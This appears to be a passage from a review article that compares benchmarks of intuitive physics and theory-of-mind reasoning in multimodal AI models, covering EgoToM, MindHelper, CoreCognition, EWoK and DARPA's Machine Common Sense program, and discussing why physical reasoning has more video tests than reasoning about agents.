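A model that accepts both video and text can take a different kind of belief test, in which it watches a person and answers a question. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists seven benchmarks that use images or video in this way, including MMToM-QA (2024) and MoMentS (2025). MMToM-QA combines video with written descriptions and has multiple-choice questions about a person's beliefs and goals.

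Asking what a person believes makes such a test easier in one respect, because the question reveals that beliefs matter and leaves a short list of candidate answers. In the tasks by Li and colleagues, a system has to track what the agent saw with no hint that this will be important. On the other hand, the videos of people are far more varied than coloured shapes on a grid, and a model needs a good deal of everyday knowledge to follow them.

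#### What a camera wearer is thinking

*EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings from cameras that people wore during activities such as cooking, sewing and repairing things. Its questions about 785 clips cover the wearer's goal (351 questions), belief at a particular moment (334) and next actions (354). One belief question might be whether someone servicing a lawn mower thinks the oil is low. A viewer who saw the person check the tank a few minutes earlier can rule that out.

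The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to infer a goal and a belief that would explain the camera wearer's later actions in each clip, without asking the wearers what they were thinking. They gave the model a written narration of the clip, including what happened after the chosen moment. The model then generated plausible wrong answers using only the narration up to that moment. The researchers removed questions that language models could answer without any information about the clip and checked the rest by hand.

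The table shows approximate accuracy in percent. The models include GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's Llama 3.1, which are several generations old.

| Question | Chance | People | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 33 | nearly 90 | over 80 |
| Belief | 25 | 70 | just over 50 |
| Next actions | 25 | 77 | just over 50 |

Questions about goals are easier partly because goals last longer. Somebody gathering wheat has the same goal for most of the clip, whereas a belief about whether a particular bundle is ready may last only seconds. The wrong answers to questions about beliefs and actions also fit the person's true goal, so knowing the goal does not help much in ruling them out.

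The gap between people and models is less certain than it appears in the table. Four colleagues of the researchers provided the human figures by answering 225 of the questions. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo and the largest Llama model to remove questions that a model could guess, which may have left a higher share of questions on which those two models' first guesses are wrong. In the questions about actions, the last frames sometimes show the next action starting, and people may have noticed this more often than the models did.

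EgoToM's belief questions also differ from a false-belief test. Most concern the state of an object or the progress of a task, and the correct answer can match reality. If the oil container is full and the person knows it, a model can choose the right answer by working out how much oil there is. The transformer that failed the false-belief task could likewise identify where the object was. A good EgoToM score is therefore evidence that a model can follow what someone is doing, but weaker evidence that it can distinguish what the person thinks from what is true.

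#### What video adds to a transcript

Li, Veerabadran and colleagues gave some models frames from the video and others the written narration, so their results show what each contributes. When a model received only the end of a clip, a frame was noticeably more useful than a line of narration. In one question about actions, the last frame showed the person reaching for the scissors, but the narration did not include this.

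The advantage shrank with longer clips. Models that read the narration improved as the researchers gave them more of it, though going beyond the last 30 seconds did not always help. Models that watched the video improved much less, partly because the test gave each of them a fixed number of frames, so a longer clip only spread the frames further apart. One open model did no better with 16 frames than with 8. People scored about the same with 5 seconds of video as with 30.

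#### Written stories

The simplest belief tests for language models are short stories. In one classic story, a character finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the correct answer is that she expects chocolate. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to these stories, such as making the bag transparent. GPT-3.5, a leading model at the time, still predicted that the character would believe the label. It failed to account for what she could see, much as the transformer on the grid had failed to account for what the agent missed.

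Developers have long since replaced the models Ullman tested. *SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes story tests from 2023 and 2024 as showing that language models could handle simple stories about one character's belief but were still unreliable at working out what one character thought about another's belief.

Human performance is not a very high standard on some of these tests. Li, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people answered only about 70 percent of belief questions correctly in one set of stories where guessing would give 50 percent. A model could therefore match people without reliably understanding belief, or beat them just by reading more carefully.

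### Using the inference to help someone

A model can identify a person's false belief without being able to work out how to respond, so MindPower, a benchmark with 590 examples, also requires a plan of action. The model takes the role of a robot and watches a complete video. In one type of task, someone has a false belief, such as thinking that an object is where they left it, and the robot should correct it. In the other, the robot should infer a person's unstated goal from their actions and help them achieve it.

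MindPower's robot only proposes actions, and only after the video has ended. Zhang, Wan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on MindPower, turned it into a live test called MindHelper. The model controls a robot in a simulated home and has to decide from moment to moment whether to step in. In one episode, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot should do nothing at first, because the mistake doesn't matter yet. When David looks for the apple and can't find it, the robot should fetch it from the refrigerator.

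The next table shows results in percent. "Timely help" is how often the robot acted at the right time in episodes when help was needed. "Correct silence" is how often it did nothing in the other episodes.

| System | Tasks completed | Timely help | Correct silence | Average of help and silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.8 | 10.6 | 99.5 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.3 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 43.3 |
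| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.0 | 12.1 | 94.3 | 53.2 |
| OneThinker | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| MindClaw | 14.4 | 35.7 | 99.9 | 67.8 |

OneThinker, a video-reasoning model, never acted in any episode, so it got a perfect score for staying silent and an average of 50 percent. GPT-5.4 did only slightly better. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted more often, but never at the right time.

These scores measure more than the understanding of belief. To complete a task, a model must detect that someone needs help, choose when to give it, and produce commands that the simulator accepts. The low rates of timely help show that most models failed before the exact commands mattered. But a model could miss the right moment because it didn't infer that David was mistaken, or because it did but tended not to interrupt.

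MindClaw, the system that Zhang, Wan and colleagues built for the test, keeps a table that records where each object is and, separately, where each person thinks it is. When the researchers removed the table, the share of tasks the system completed fell from 14.4 percent to zero. Without it, the system did not start planning an action in about three quarters of the cases that called for one.

The table makes explicit the distinction that the transformer failed to make on the grid. MindClaw also has another advantage over the other models, a set of rules for when to update the table, reason about someone's mind or act. A language model wrote these rules by comparing successful and failed practice runs, and the other models had no such practice. Without the rules, MindClaw completed only 3.1 percent of tasks, slightly fewer than GPT-5.4. Even with both the table and the rules, it completed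 only about one task in seven.

### Social behaviour in generated video

SVBench tests whether video generators can show the sensible social response to a scene. Peng, Wang and colleagues turned 30 classic psychology experiments into prompts that describe a situation but not its outcome. In one, a woman keeps reaching for a pen under a table while a boy watches. A good video would show the boy helping her.

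Gemini 2.5 Pro judges each video on five yes-or-no points: whether it shows the intended psychological effect, follows the prompt, has people behave sensibly, makes cues such as gaze clear, and looks plausible. The score is the percentage of points awarded. Over 15 tasks, OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro scored 79.6 percent and Google's Veo 3.1 scored 72.4 percent. The other six video generators scored between 27.6 and 56.4 percent.

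Three of the five points concern the prompt, the cues and the picture, so a generator can earn many of them without getting the social response right. Human raters who checked a sample of 160 videos were more generous than Gemini about the picture but stricter about whether the intended effect appeared and the behaviour made sense. Single-task scores are also uncertain because each is based on at most nine prompts per generator. On helping someone reach an object, Sora 2 Pro scored 62 percent and Hailuo, which is generally weaker, scored 69, a difference too small to rank them.

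None of the 15 tasks tests beliefs. The generators typically produce clips of five to ten seconds, which is too short to show someone putting an object away, leaving before it is removed, and coming back to look for it. Peng, Wang and colleagues therefore placed all five of their mental-state experiments in a separate set for longer videos. They conclude that even the strongest generators fail systematically at inferences about belief, but their main results cannot support this. In the closest of the 15 tasks, one person must take account of what another can see in order to help them. Sora 2 Pro scored 84 percent on this task and Veo 3.1 scored 53 percent.

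## What happens when the same models are tested in both domains

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 77 percent on IntPhys 2 but 54 percent on the physical questions in the benchmark of everyday visual reasoning from *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Guessing gets half the answers right on IntPhys 2 but almost none on the newer benchmark, which requires models to answer in their own words. If one model's scores on two physics tests can differ this much, comparing a physics score from one benchmark with an agent score from another can't show which domain is harder for AI.

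Several studies have tested the same models on both social and physical questions. This removes the differences between models, but the questions can still differ in difficulty, format and medium, and the results conflict on which domain is harder. Language models have done better on social questions than on physical ones in text, but most current multimodal models do worse on social questions when the questions are about photographs and videos.

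### Block towers, astronauts and a blue agent

*Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in the areas that Lake and colleagues singled out in 2016: intuitive physics, causal reasoning and intuitive psychology. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4V, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and three much smaller open models, Fuyu, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2. Each received still images and answered questions in words.

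For physics, the researchers showed the models 100 photographs of wooden block towers and asked whether each tower was stable. The 107 people who took the same test were right only 65.6 percent of the time. GPT-4V did slightly better than chance. Claude 3 also scored a little above chance, but not by a statistically reliable margin, and the three open models did no better than chance.

One of the psychology tasks closely resembles the astronaut task in the later LIRAS study, in which the model infers from the astronaut's route how hard each terrain is to cross and how valuable each package is. In the other task, a red agent on a grid has ten steps to reach a star, while a blue agent pushes or pulls boxes to help or hinder the red agent. The model judges what the blue agent was trying to do and whether the red agent would have reached the star on its own.

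Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also measured how well the models' answers matched people's. The table gives R², the share of the variation in people's answers that another set of answers explains. The human column compares individuals with the human average, and the last column gives the model that came closest. Two of the questions are classed as causal reasoning, but they concern physical objects.

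| Question | People | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Is this tower stable? | 0.35 | 0.07 (GPT-4V) |
| How responsible is this block for holding up the others? | 0.27 | 0.03 (GPT-4V) |
| Would ball B have gone through the gate without ball A? | 0.70 | 0.19 (Fuyu) |
| Was the blue agent helping or hindering? | 0.86 | 0.04 (Otter) |
| Would the red agent have reached the star alone? | 0.69 | 0.03 (Claude 3) |

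People agreed strongly with each other about helping and much less about the towers, but the models matched human judgements no better on helping than on the towers. Relative to how much people agreed with each other, the models were therefore further from human judgement in psychology than in physics. On the astronaut task, R² was at most 0.04 for terrain costs and 0.11 for package values.

But the towers were photographs, while both psychology tasks used simple drawings that the models had trouble reading. Even GPT-4V and Claude 3 struggled to count the boxes in the grid, which never contains more than three, and a model that can't find the boxes is unlikely to work out why somebody moved one. Most of the models also miscounted the astronaut's packages.

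The two-ball task tests physics with a drawing, so it helps show whether the models struggled with the psychology or with the drawings. The two strongest models also did badly on this task. GPT-4V gave the maximum rating to every question about what would have happened without ball A, and Claude 3's ratings of whether ball B went through the gate tended to run opposite to people's. Some of the apparent weakness in psychology was therefore probably a weakness with diagrams. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues expected the models to do better on psychology with realistic images of people.

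The results are also old, since the study used versions of GPT-4V and Claude 3 from November 2023 and February 2024. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 made judgments similar to people's about how hard terrain was to cross in the LIRAS study.

### Social questions in text

Written questions don't require a model to interpret pictures. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, 2025) describes 4,374 written items on 11 areas of everyday knowledge. In each item, the model must match a sentence with the context that makes it plausible, and the alternatives differ only slightly. An item on social interactions might depend on whether one person is helping or hindering another, while an item on spatial relations might depend on whether something is to the left or right.

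All 20 open language models in the study did worse than people. They did best on social interactions and social properties, and worst on physical and spatial relations. We would expect the opposite if reasoning about people were simply harder for AI than reasoning about objects.

Training on text could explain this order. People often write about who helped whom and why, but they rarely say where the cup stood relative to the plate, because readers can picture it or don't need to know. The social items may also be inherently easier, so the ranking doesn't prove this explanation. The models had between 1.3 billion and 70 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about today's largest models.

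Two very small models gave a less clear result. *BabyReasoningBench* (Dhole, 2026) turned 19 classic developmental psychology experiments into multiple-choice questions, with help from GPT-5.2. The two models are versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, trained on small text collections that include speech to children. One collection is ten times as large as the other.

The model trained on less data got 7 of 11 questions about physical cause and effect right, and the model trained on more data got all 11. On the four false-belief tasks, which have 44 questions in total, they got 27 and 33 right, respectively. The model trained on less data was therefore about equally accurate in physics (64 percent) and false belief (61 percent), while the other was more accurate in physics (100 percent) than in false belief (75 percent).

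Eleven questions are too few to support a conclusion about physics, especially as ten are variants of the other one. The belief scores also depended heavily on the format. The model with more training got 10 of 11 right on a task adapted from an infant study of false belief, but 7 of 11 on the standard story in which an object is moved while its owner is away. Dhole calls these models' belief reasoning fragile rather than absent, and notes that most of the tasks are trivial for frontier models when presented in text. The benchmark therefore can't show which domain is harder for frontier models.

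### What others want and what others see

Neither domain is a single ability, and a model may be good at one part of psychology and bad at another. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) found such a difference when they tested 230 models on CoreCognition, a benchmark of 1,503 questions about images and videos that covers 12 abilities.

The table shows percent accuracy on the six abilities closest to intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. One of the six is itself labeled "intuitive physics" in the benchmark and concerns how things interact. Mechanical reasoning means working out how a system will respond to an action, or which action produced its current state.

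| Ability | People | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | 88 | 53 | 57 | 32 |
| Continuity | 79 | 63 | 64 | 61 |
| Intuitive physics | 92 | 59 | 75 | 52 |
| Mechanical reasoning | 88 | 78 | 85 | 69 |
| Seeing what others see | 92 | 43 | 55 | 35 |
| Seeing what others want | 82 | 85 | 88 | 74 |

GPT-4o and o1 did better than people at working out what someone wants, but far worse at working out what someone can see. Results on physical abilities were just as uneven, and all three models did much better on mechanical reasoning than on object permanence, which infants show signs of in their first year.

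Li, Gao and colleagues attribute the pattern to when children develop each ability, regardless of its domain. They found that models do well on abilities that children acquire late, such as mechanical reasoning and understanding intentions, and poorly on most of those that children acquire early. Increasing model size also improved performance more on the late abilities. Larger models did worse at judging what others see, and the researchers suspect this is because they increasingly answer from the camera's viewpoint.

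It is less clear whether age of acquisition is the real cause. The same split would appear if the questions on later abilities resembled common internet material, such as captioned photographs of people doing recognizable things. Li, Gao and colleagues consider this possibility. To test for shortcuts, they changed the images for 45 questions so that the correct answer was reversed. A model that gets the original right and the altered version wrong has probably answered from what such images usually show. Some of the largest models, including GPT-4o, scored well on the originals but below chance on the altered versions. The 45 pairs are too few to tell whether models take shortcuts more often in one domain than in the other.

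Of the 30 models in the published scores, 23 did better on what others want than on what others see. The other seven, most of them reasoning models, did much better on what others see. QVQ-72B, for example, scored 83 percent on what others see and 31 percent on what others want. These high scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's text, which states that reasoning models did worse than comparable ordinary models on what others see. A mix-up in the columns for these seven models would explain the discrepancy, but until someone checks, the difference between the two abilities is reliable only for the other 23.

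### Current models on photographs and videos

The models in CoreCognition date from 2025 or earlier. Guo and colleagues tested 25 newer ones in October 2026. Their benchmark has 522 questions in four domains, with 288 about photographs or other images and 234 about videos. One physical question is whether a vehicle could fit between two parked cars, and one social question is why a person stops running after a bus.

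Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and reviewers kept 15 percent. They rejected questions that anyone could answer just by looking closely, and those on which the reviewers could not all agree. The tested model writes a free-form answer, and another model, Claude Opus 5, checks it against a list of points that a correct answer must contain. Two judges from other developers agreed with Claude Opus 5 on more than 95 percent of the answers they checked.

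The table shows percent accuracy for a selection of the models. The average covers all 25.

| | Physical | Social | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.9 | 89.1 | 5.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 46.1 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.9 | 34.8 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.5 | 40.0 | −2.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38.1 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 35.2 | 21.0 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.4 | 15.5 | 11.9 |
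| Average of 25 models | 32.6 | 24.4 | 8.2 |

Social understanding was the weakest of the four domains for 21 of the 25 models. This is the best evidence so far that psychology is harder than physics for current models. It is still not very strong, partly because all the models answered the same 110 social questions, and a handful of unusually difficult ones would lower every model's score. People also made about twice as many errors on the social questions as on the physical ones.

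The social questions also use video more often than the physical ones (about three quarters compared with about a third), and the models scored 7.3 points lower on video than on images. If video lowered scores equally in every domain, this imbalance would account for about three points of the eight-point gap between the physical and social averages. The imbalance is greatest for theory of mind, where 46 of the 51 questions use video, because it usually takes time to see what someone intends.

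Google's models are the exception. The four that Guo and colleagues tested averaged 34.9 percent on physical questions and 35.0 percent on social ones, even though they too did worse on video than on images. Some developers seem either to have dealt better with whatever makes social questions hard for most models, or to have done relatively less well on physics.

#### Differences inside each domain

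GPT-6 Astra's scores vary more within the physical domain than between the two domains. It correctly answered 60 percent of questions about hidden objects and properties, but only 22 percent of questions about which spaces an object or person could reach. In the social domain, it scored 45 percent on theory of mind and 47 percent on social roles and norms. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, scored 59 percent on reachable spaces and 27 percent on theory of mind. Only 27 questions cover reachable spaces, so neither model's score on them is precise. Still, a benchmark with more of those questions and fewer about hidden objects would have made physics look harder than psychology for GPT-6 Astra.

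Researchers also divide the two domains differently. Guo and colleagues count working out what is visible from another position as physical reasoning, while Li, Gao and colleagues count the closely related ability to see what others see as reasoning about agents. Moving this one ability from one domain to the other could change which domain models score higher in.

#### Why models failed the social questions

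Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In theory-of-mind failures, models missed a decisive visual cue 39 percent of the time, misinterpreted someone's intention 23 percent of the time, and misidentified a person or object 22 percent of the time. On questions about social roles, misidentification was the most common cause of failure, at 40 percent. A model that mistakes the customer for the waiter will misjudge what each owes the other, even if it has plenty of information about restaurants.

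The researchers also ran some models inside software that lets them examine an image repeatedly, for instance by zooming in. On a subset of 388 questions, this raised Claude Opus 5's score by 18 points on social questions and 15 on physical ones, and Claude Fable 5.1's by 22 and 15. Zooming in adds no knowledge of human motives, so these gains suggest that many of the social failures began as errors in perceiving the image.

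Correct answers are also harder to verify in intuitive psychology than in intuitive physics. One could in principle measure whether a car fits into a gap, but nobody asked the person who stopped running why they stopped. Guo and colleagues therefore treat theory-of-mind scores as a measure of agreement with the annotators, who may share assumptions that people elsewhere would not.

### Whether the medium decides which domain is harder

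A written description often includes psychological information that a viewer would have to infer. The sentence "Ana ran for the bus" includes Ana's goal, but someone watching a video sees only a woman running and has to notice the bus. In a photograph, it may not even be clear that she is running. Physical information can be easier to get from a picture, which shows the size and position of every object at once, while a writer would need a paragraph to describe them. Compared with physics questions, social questions should therefore be easier in text and harder in pictures.

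EWoK and *Humanity's Sixth Sense* fit this prediction, but they used different models, questions and ways of answering. Each controls for part of the problem. EWoK presents both domains in text, so a difference in medium can't explain why its social items were easier. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo and colleagues removed the images and videos to check whether models could answer from the question alone. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell to 5.5 percent on physical questions and 4.8 percent on social ones, so what a model knows from text gives neither domain an advantage without the images or videos.

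Scores also depend on how many video frames a model receives. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.9 points higher on the video questions with up to 500 frames than with 10. Showing models only a few frames would lower scores more in the social domain, because it relies more on video.

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 on six tasks. One uses stories to test reasoning about beliefs and emotions. Another shows a shape and asks which of two others is the same shape rotated, rather than a mirror image. All the models, including GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored roughly at chance on rotation. The researchers tried rewording the question for some of the models, but no version reliably helped. The models did relatively well on vocabulary, sentence understanding and mathematics.

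This compares spatial and verbal tasks more than it compares physics and psychology. Mentally rotating a shape involves no expectation about whether objects persist or fall, and the belief task uses stories while the rotation task uses pictures. But the results do show that a model can do well on verbal tasks and very badly on a visual one. They also show that what is harder for children need not be harder for models. Children found some types of belief and emotion question harder than others, while the models did about equally well on all of them.

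To separate the effect of the medium from that of the domain, researchers would need physical and social questions that people find equally hard, and would need to present each situation both in words and on video. None of these studies did this. EgoToM came close for social questions by comparing written narrations with video, but it had no physical questions.

Even that experiment would leave one difficulty, because a social scene on video is also a physical scene. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) made 500 animations in the style of Heider and Simmel's film, each showing two agents of different sizes and strengths moving around a flat scene with walls and objects. The agents may cooperate, compete, obstruct each other or pursue unrelated goals. Across 100 test videos, people identified an agent's goal from 36 possibilities 78 percent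 of the time, and the relationship between the agents 89 percent of the time.

In some of the videos, the agents compete to move the same object to different corners, and often both hold it and pull. A network trained to recognize social relationships from movement got the relationship wrong in every one of these videos. It often classified the agents as sharing a goal, probably because they and the object moved together. To see the conflict, a viewer has to notice that the object isn't moving as it would if both agents were pulling the same way. An inverse-planning program that simulates forces and collisions identified the relationship correctly in 91 percent of these videos. Over the whole test, it was more accurate than both Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of the program that planned without simulating physics.

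The program identified the agents' goals in only 59 percent of the contests, compared with 76 percent for people, often because it mistook an agent that wanted the object for one that wanted to thwart its rival. Both the network and the program would lose points on a social benchmark for these videos, but the network's error came from its handling of physics, while the program simulated the physics and still misidentified the goal.

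## Why physical reasoning has been tested more, and what stays untested about agents

Intuitive physics has about eight infant-style video tests, while intuitive psychology has three. The pattern reverses for written tests, where researchers have produced dozens of stories, dialogues and question sets about what people believe, want and feel. Physical reasoning has therefore been tested more only in video, and a good explanation has to account for both patterns.

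### Counting the tests

The surveys that list these benchmarks each cover one domain and follow their own rules, so their totals are only roughly comparable.

The narrowest count includes only tests that compare a model's reactions to expected and unexpected videos. *A Survey on Machine Learning Approaches for Modelling Intuitive Physics* (Duan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) lists four such physics works: IntPhys, ADEPT, the 2018 videos by Piloto and colleagues, and a 2021 study by Dasgupta and colleagues. Physical Concepts, InfLevel-lab, GRASP and IntPhys 2 bring the total to eight, or seven if Piloto's 2018 videos and Physical Concepts count as one set. The three agent tests are BIB, AGENT and the set of eight tasks by Li and colleagues. Treger and Ullman's test also comes from an infant experiment, but viewers choose between pictures of what happens next, so it is not counted here.

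Broader surveys show a different pattern. Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, reviewed 16 physics benchmarks. In 11, the model only observes, and in the other five it acts, for example by placing a ball so that two other objects touch. For reasoning about agents, Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025), in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compiled a table of 42 entries, of which 31 use only text and 11 use cartoons, images, grids or simulated worlds.

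| Type of test | Physics | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Infant-style, with expected and unexpected videos | 8 | 3 |
| Any pictures, video or simulation, in one survey per domain | 16 | 11 |
| Text only, in the same two surveys | not covered | 31 |

IntPhys, BIB and AGENT appear in both of the first two rows.

The surveys' selection rules exaggerate the contrast between video and text. Sarıtaş and colleagues set out to review tests for language models, so text was bound to dominate. Melnik and colleagues left out most robotics benchmarks, as well as question-answering benchmarks that require no understanding of physics. *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025) lists several written physics tests, but many of them resemble exams. *ChronoPhyBench* (2026) describes two, UGPhysics and PHYBench, as sets of university-level or competition-style problems. A model could solve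 those with equations even if it could not predict that a hidden cup continues to exist.

Most visual physics tests are not about what infants know either. Of the 16 that Melnik and colleagues reviewed, 13 involve collisions and nine involve falling, but only three hide an object from view. Intuitive physics has a large lead over intuitive psychology in tests of collisions and a smaller one in tests of object permanence.

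Both surveys are now out of date. Physics benchmarks published in 2026 include *WorldBench*, *PhysicsMind* and *DominoBench*, which tests multi-step reasoning from still images. Researchers have also published more video-based tests of reasoning about people's minds, such as *EgoToM* and *MindHelper*, so it is unclear whether the gap between 16 and 11 has widened.

The number of benchmarks is also a poor guide to how much researchers use them. Garrido and colleagues ran V-JEPA on three infant-style physics benchmarks in a single study, and other teams have reused the same ones since. As of 2024, Bortoletto and colleagues knew of no paper by another team that had used AGENT. Physics' lead in published results is therefore probably larger than its eight-to-three lead in benchmarks.

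### A program that paid for both

One large public program in this area, Machine Common Sense, paid for tests in both domains, so funding alone may not explain why physical reasoning has been tested more. The program belonged to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and its public description, DARPA's *MCS*, names both intuitive physics and intuitive psychology as parts of common sense. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge the program's support for BIB, and IBM Research's *IBM, MIT and Harvard release “Common Sense AI” dataset at ICML 2021* (2021) describes AGENT as part of a multi-year project with DARPA.

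DARPA's call for proposals, *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), set out two strategies. One was to build a system that learns from experience, like a child, and the other was to build one that learns by reading the Web, like a research librarian. For the Web-reading system, DARPA chose question sets, including one on physical interactions and one on social interactions. For the system that learns from experience, it chose three domains (objects, agents and places) and asked for the abilities children have by 18 months.

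DARPA wanted to test the childlike systems at three levels. In prediction, a system watches a video and signals whether the outcome violates its expectations. In experience learning, it has to learn the properties of a new object, agent or place. In problem solving, it has to use what it knows to complete a task.

By the fourth year, DARPA wanted systems to match human performance on 80 percent of the prediction milestones for objects, agents and places. For experience learning, the target was 80 percent for objects but 50 percent for agents and places. DARPA described these figures as the expected pace of technology development, so it expected slower progress on agents, although the call does not explain why. A test of preference arguably belongs at the harder level of experience learning even when it only asks for a prediction, because the viewer first has to learn from the familiarization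 what a new agent likes.

*Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* (Moore, Oakes and colleagues, 2022) describes how one of the program's evaluation teams carried out the plan. The list of concepts to test had eight for objects, seven for agents and seven for places. Others in the evaluation effort were responsible for four of the agent concepts, including preferences and efficient action. By 2022 Moore and colleagues had built eight violation-of-expectation tasks of their own, and used this method mainly for objects.

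Their continuity test shows how thoroughly a physics test can separate the causes of failure. An object crosses a room, sometimes passing behind two screens, and in the implausible version it never appears in the gap between them. The team varied the object's path (straight across, towards or away from the viewer, or tossed in an arc), whether there were screens, whether the system had trained on that object, and whether the event was plausible. The resulting 24 combinations let the team see whether a system failed on arcs, for instance, or on unfamiliar shapes.

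On plausible scenes, the program's AI systems did better on average when nothing hid the object. They also did better when it moved in a straight line than when it flew in an arc. All of them were more likely to call a plausible scene implausible than to call an implausible scene plausible. *PhyDetEx* later found the opposite bias in most vision-language models, so a correction that helps one type of system could make another worse.

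Research funding in general may be less balanced than the program. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, describe growing investment in world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, such as Google DeepMind's Genie and Nvidia's Cosmos. Companies that sell these systems have a reason to test physical prediction. Even DARPA's publicity emphasized the physical side, presenting the program's recent experiments as improvements in robot performance (DARPA, 2022).

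### Why agents have fewer video tests

Nobody has tested the possible explanations for the shortage of agent tests against one another. Researchers have documented many of the facts behind these explanations, but in every case it is an inference that those facts led to the shortage.

#### Right answers

Shu and colleagues credit graphics and physics engines with making many synthetic datasets possible, including IntPhys. When an engine calculates where a ball will land, that result is also the correct answer to the test. For AGENT, the engine could draw the walls and ramps, but the team had to decide for itself what an agent should do and then check that adults agreed.

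The extra work in testing reasoning about agents is in deciding what a viewer should expect, not in producing enough video, since BIB has 28,000 training episodes. Moore and colleagues could change an object's path from a line to an arc without changing the right answer, but a change to an agent's path usually changes what a viewer should infer about its goal or efficiency, so the designer has to work out the answer again.

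Even then, some answers about agents remain uncertain. An object that passes through a wall has broken a physical law, but an agent that chooses a different toy may have grown bored with the first one. Gandhi et al. and Li et al. both include endings about which a viewer should have little or no expectation.

This uncertainty may have discouraged people from making agent tests, although that is an inference. It is consistent with the large number of written tests, because a story can state outright what a character wants and has seen, which leaves much less room than an animation does to dispute what the character will do.

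The physics benchmarks offer some indirect support, since tests of hidden causes seem to be scarce there too. Melnik and colleagues distinguish properties visible in a single image, such as size, from properties that only an interaction reveals, such as electric charge, or mass when size gives no clue to it. A preference is similarly hidden until the agent chooses. Only two of the 16 physics benchmarks depend on properties of this kind. In many of the others, mass matters but heavier objects are also larger, so a model can judge mass from one frame.

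#### What the models can watch

Agent tests are also longer. AGENT's videos last 5.6 to 25.2 seconds, and a BIB episode has eight familiarization videos before the test. V-JEPA processes about two seconds of IntPhys video at a time, so it could not use information from familiarization videos to interpret a test video. A team testing such a network would naturally choose physics tests. This too is an inference, and it applies less as models with longer memories appear.

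BIB's rules also exclude standard inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Gandhi and colleagues did not test it because it requires trying out actions in the environment, and BIB only lets a model watch. They chose this restriction because infants in the laboratory also only watch, but it prevents many researchers who study agents' goals from using their usual tools on the benchmark.

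#### Demand from robotics and video generation

Designers of physics tests often mention the demand for them. *NovPhy* (2023), which tests physical reasoning in unfamiliar situations, says the subject matters because reliance on autonomous systems is growing. Duan and colleagues say that robots and other embodied systems need intuitive physics to be safe. PAI-Bench, as described in *PhysAI-Bench* (2026), has 2,808 items from settings that include driving, robotics and industry. *WorldBench* tests the physics of video world models, and *PhysicsMind* points out that video generators still often produce physically implausible motion.

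Driving and robotics also require some understanding of people. A car has to predict whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb, but engineers can often forecast the pedestrian's path without considering what the pedestrian wants. Shu and colleagues say that earlier machine-learning research on human behaviour typically classified or predicted patterns of motion, whereas AGENT tests reasoning about mental states. Demand for systems that deal with people may therefore have led to much more work on movement than on goals.

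Demand could also explain why psychology was tested in writing. Language models became the most widely used AI systems, and people wanted to know whether these models understood what a user believed or felt. If demand is the explanation, researchers tested physics in video and psychology in text because each ability was immediately useful in that form. Demand explains the pattern about as well as the difficulty of agreeing on answers does, and both explanations could easily be true.

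#### Successors to old tests

When models nearly solve a benchmark, somebody builds a harder one, as Bordes and colleagues did with IntPhys 2. Researchers have had less reason to build a harder version of BIB, because the trained networks still fail several of its tasks.

Saturation explains only part of the growth in physics tests, however. PHYRE, a 2019 benchmark of simple puzzles with falling balls, was far from solved when newer interactive tests joined it. The best score Melnik and colleagues found on types of puzzle that a system had not trained on was 56 percent, on a measure that rewards solving a puzzle in few attempts. *NovPhy* argues for a new test because none of the older ones tested how a system copes with something new, not because they had become too easy. Li and colleagues extended the agent tests for a similar reason, building eight tasks to cover abilities that BIB had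 left out.

### Which abilities the agent tests cover

The table shows which abilities each infant-style agent test covers. It includes Treger and Ullman's test, despite its different format, because current models have been evaluated on it.

| Ability | BIB | AGENT | Li and colleagues | Treger and Ullman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals are objects, not places | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Preferences belong to particular agents | yes | – | – | – |
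| Efficient action | yes | yes | – | – |
| Agents that have acted inefficiently | yes | – | – | – |
| Instrumental steps | yes | – | – | – |
| Trade-offs between cost and reward | – | yes | – | – |
| Hidden obstacles | – | yes | – | – |
| True and false beliefs | – | – | yes | – |
| Helping and hindering | – | – | yes | – |
| Affiliation | – | – | yes | – |
| Telling agents from objects | – | – | yes | yes |

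Eight of the 11 abilities appear in only one test, so a flaw in that test could go unnoticed. In physics, several benchmarks cover permanence, so researchers could use InfLevel-lab when the IntPhys videos proved flawed. They could not do the same for false belief, because the table lists only one test of it.

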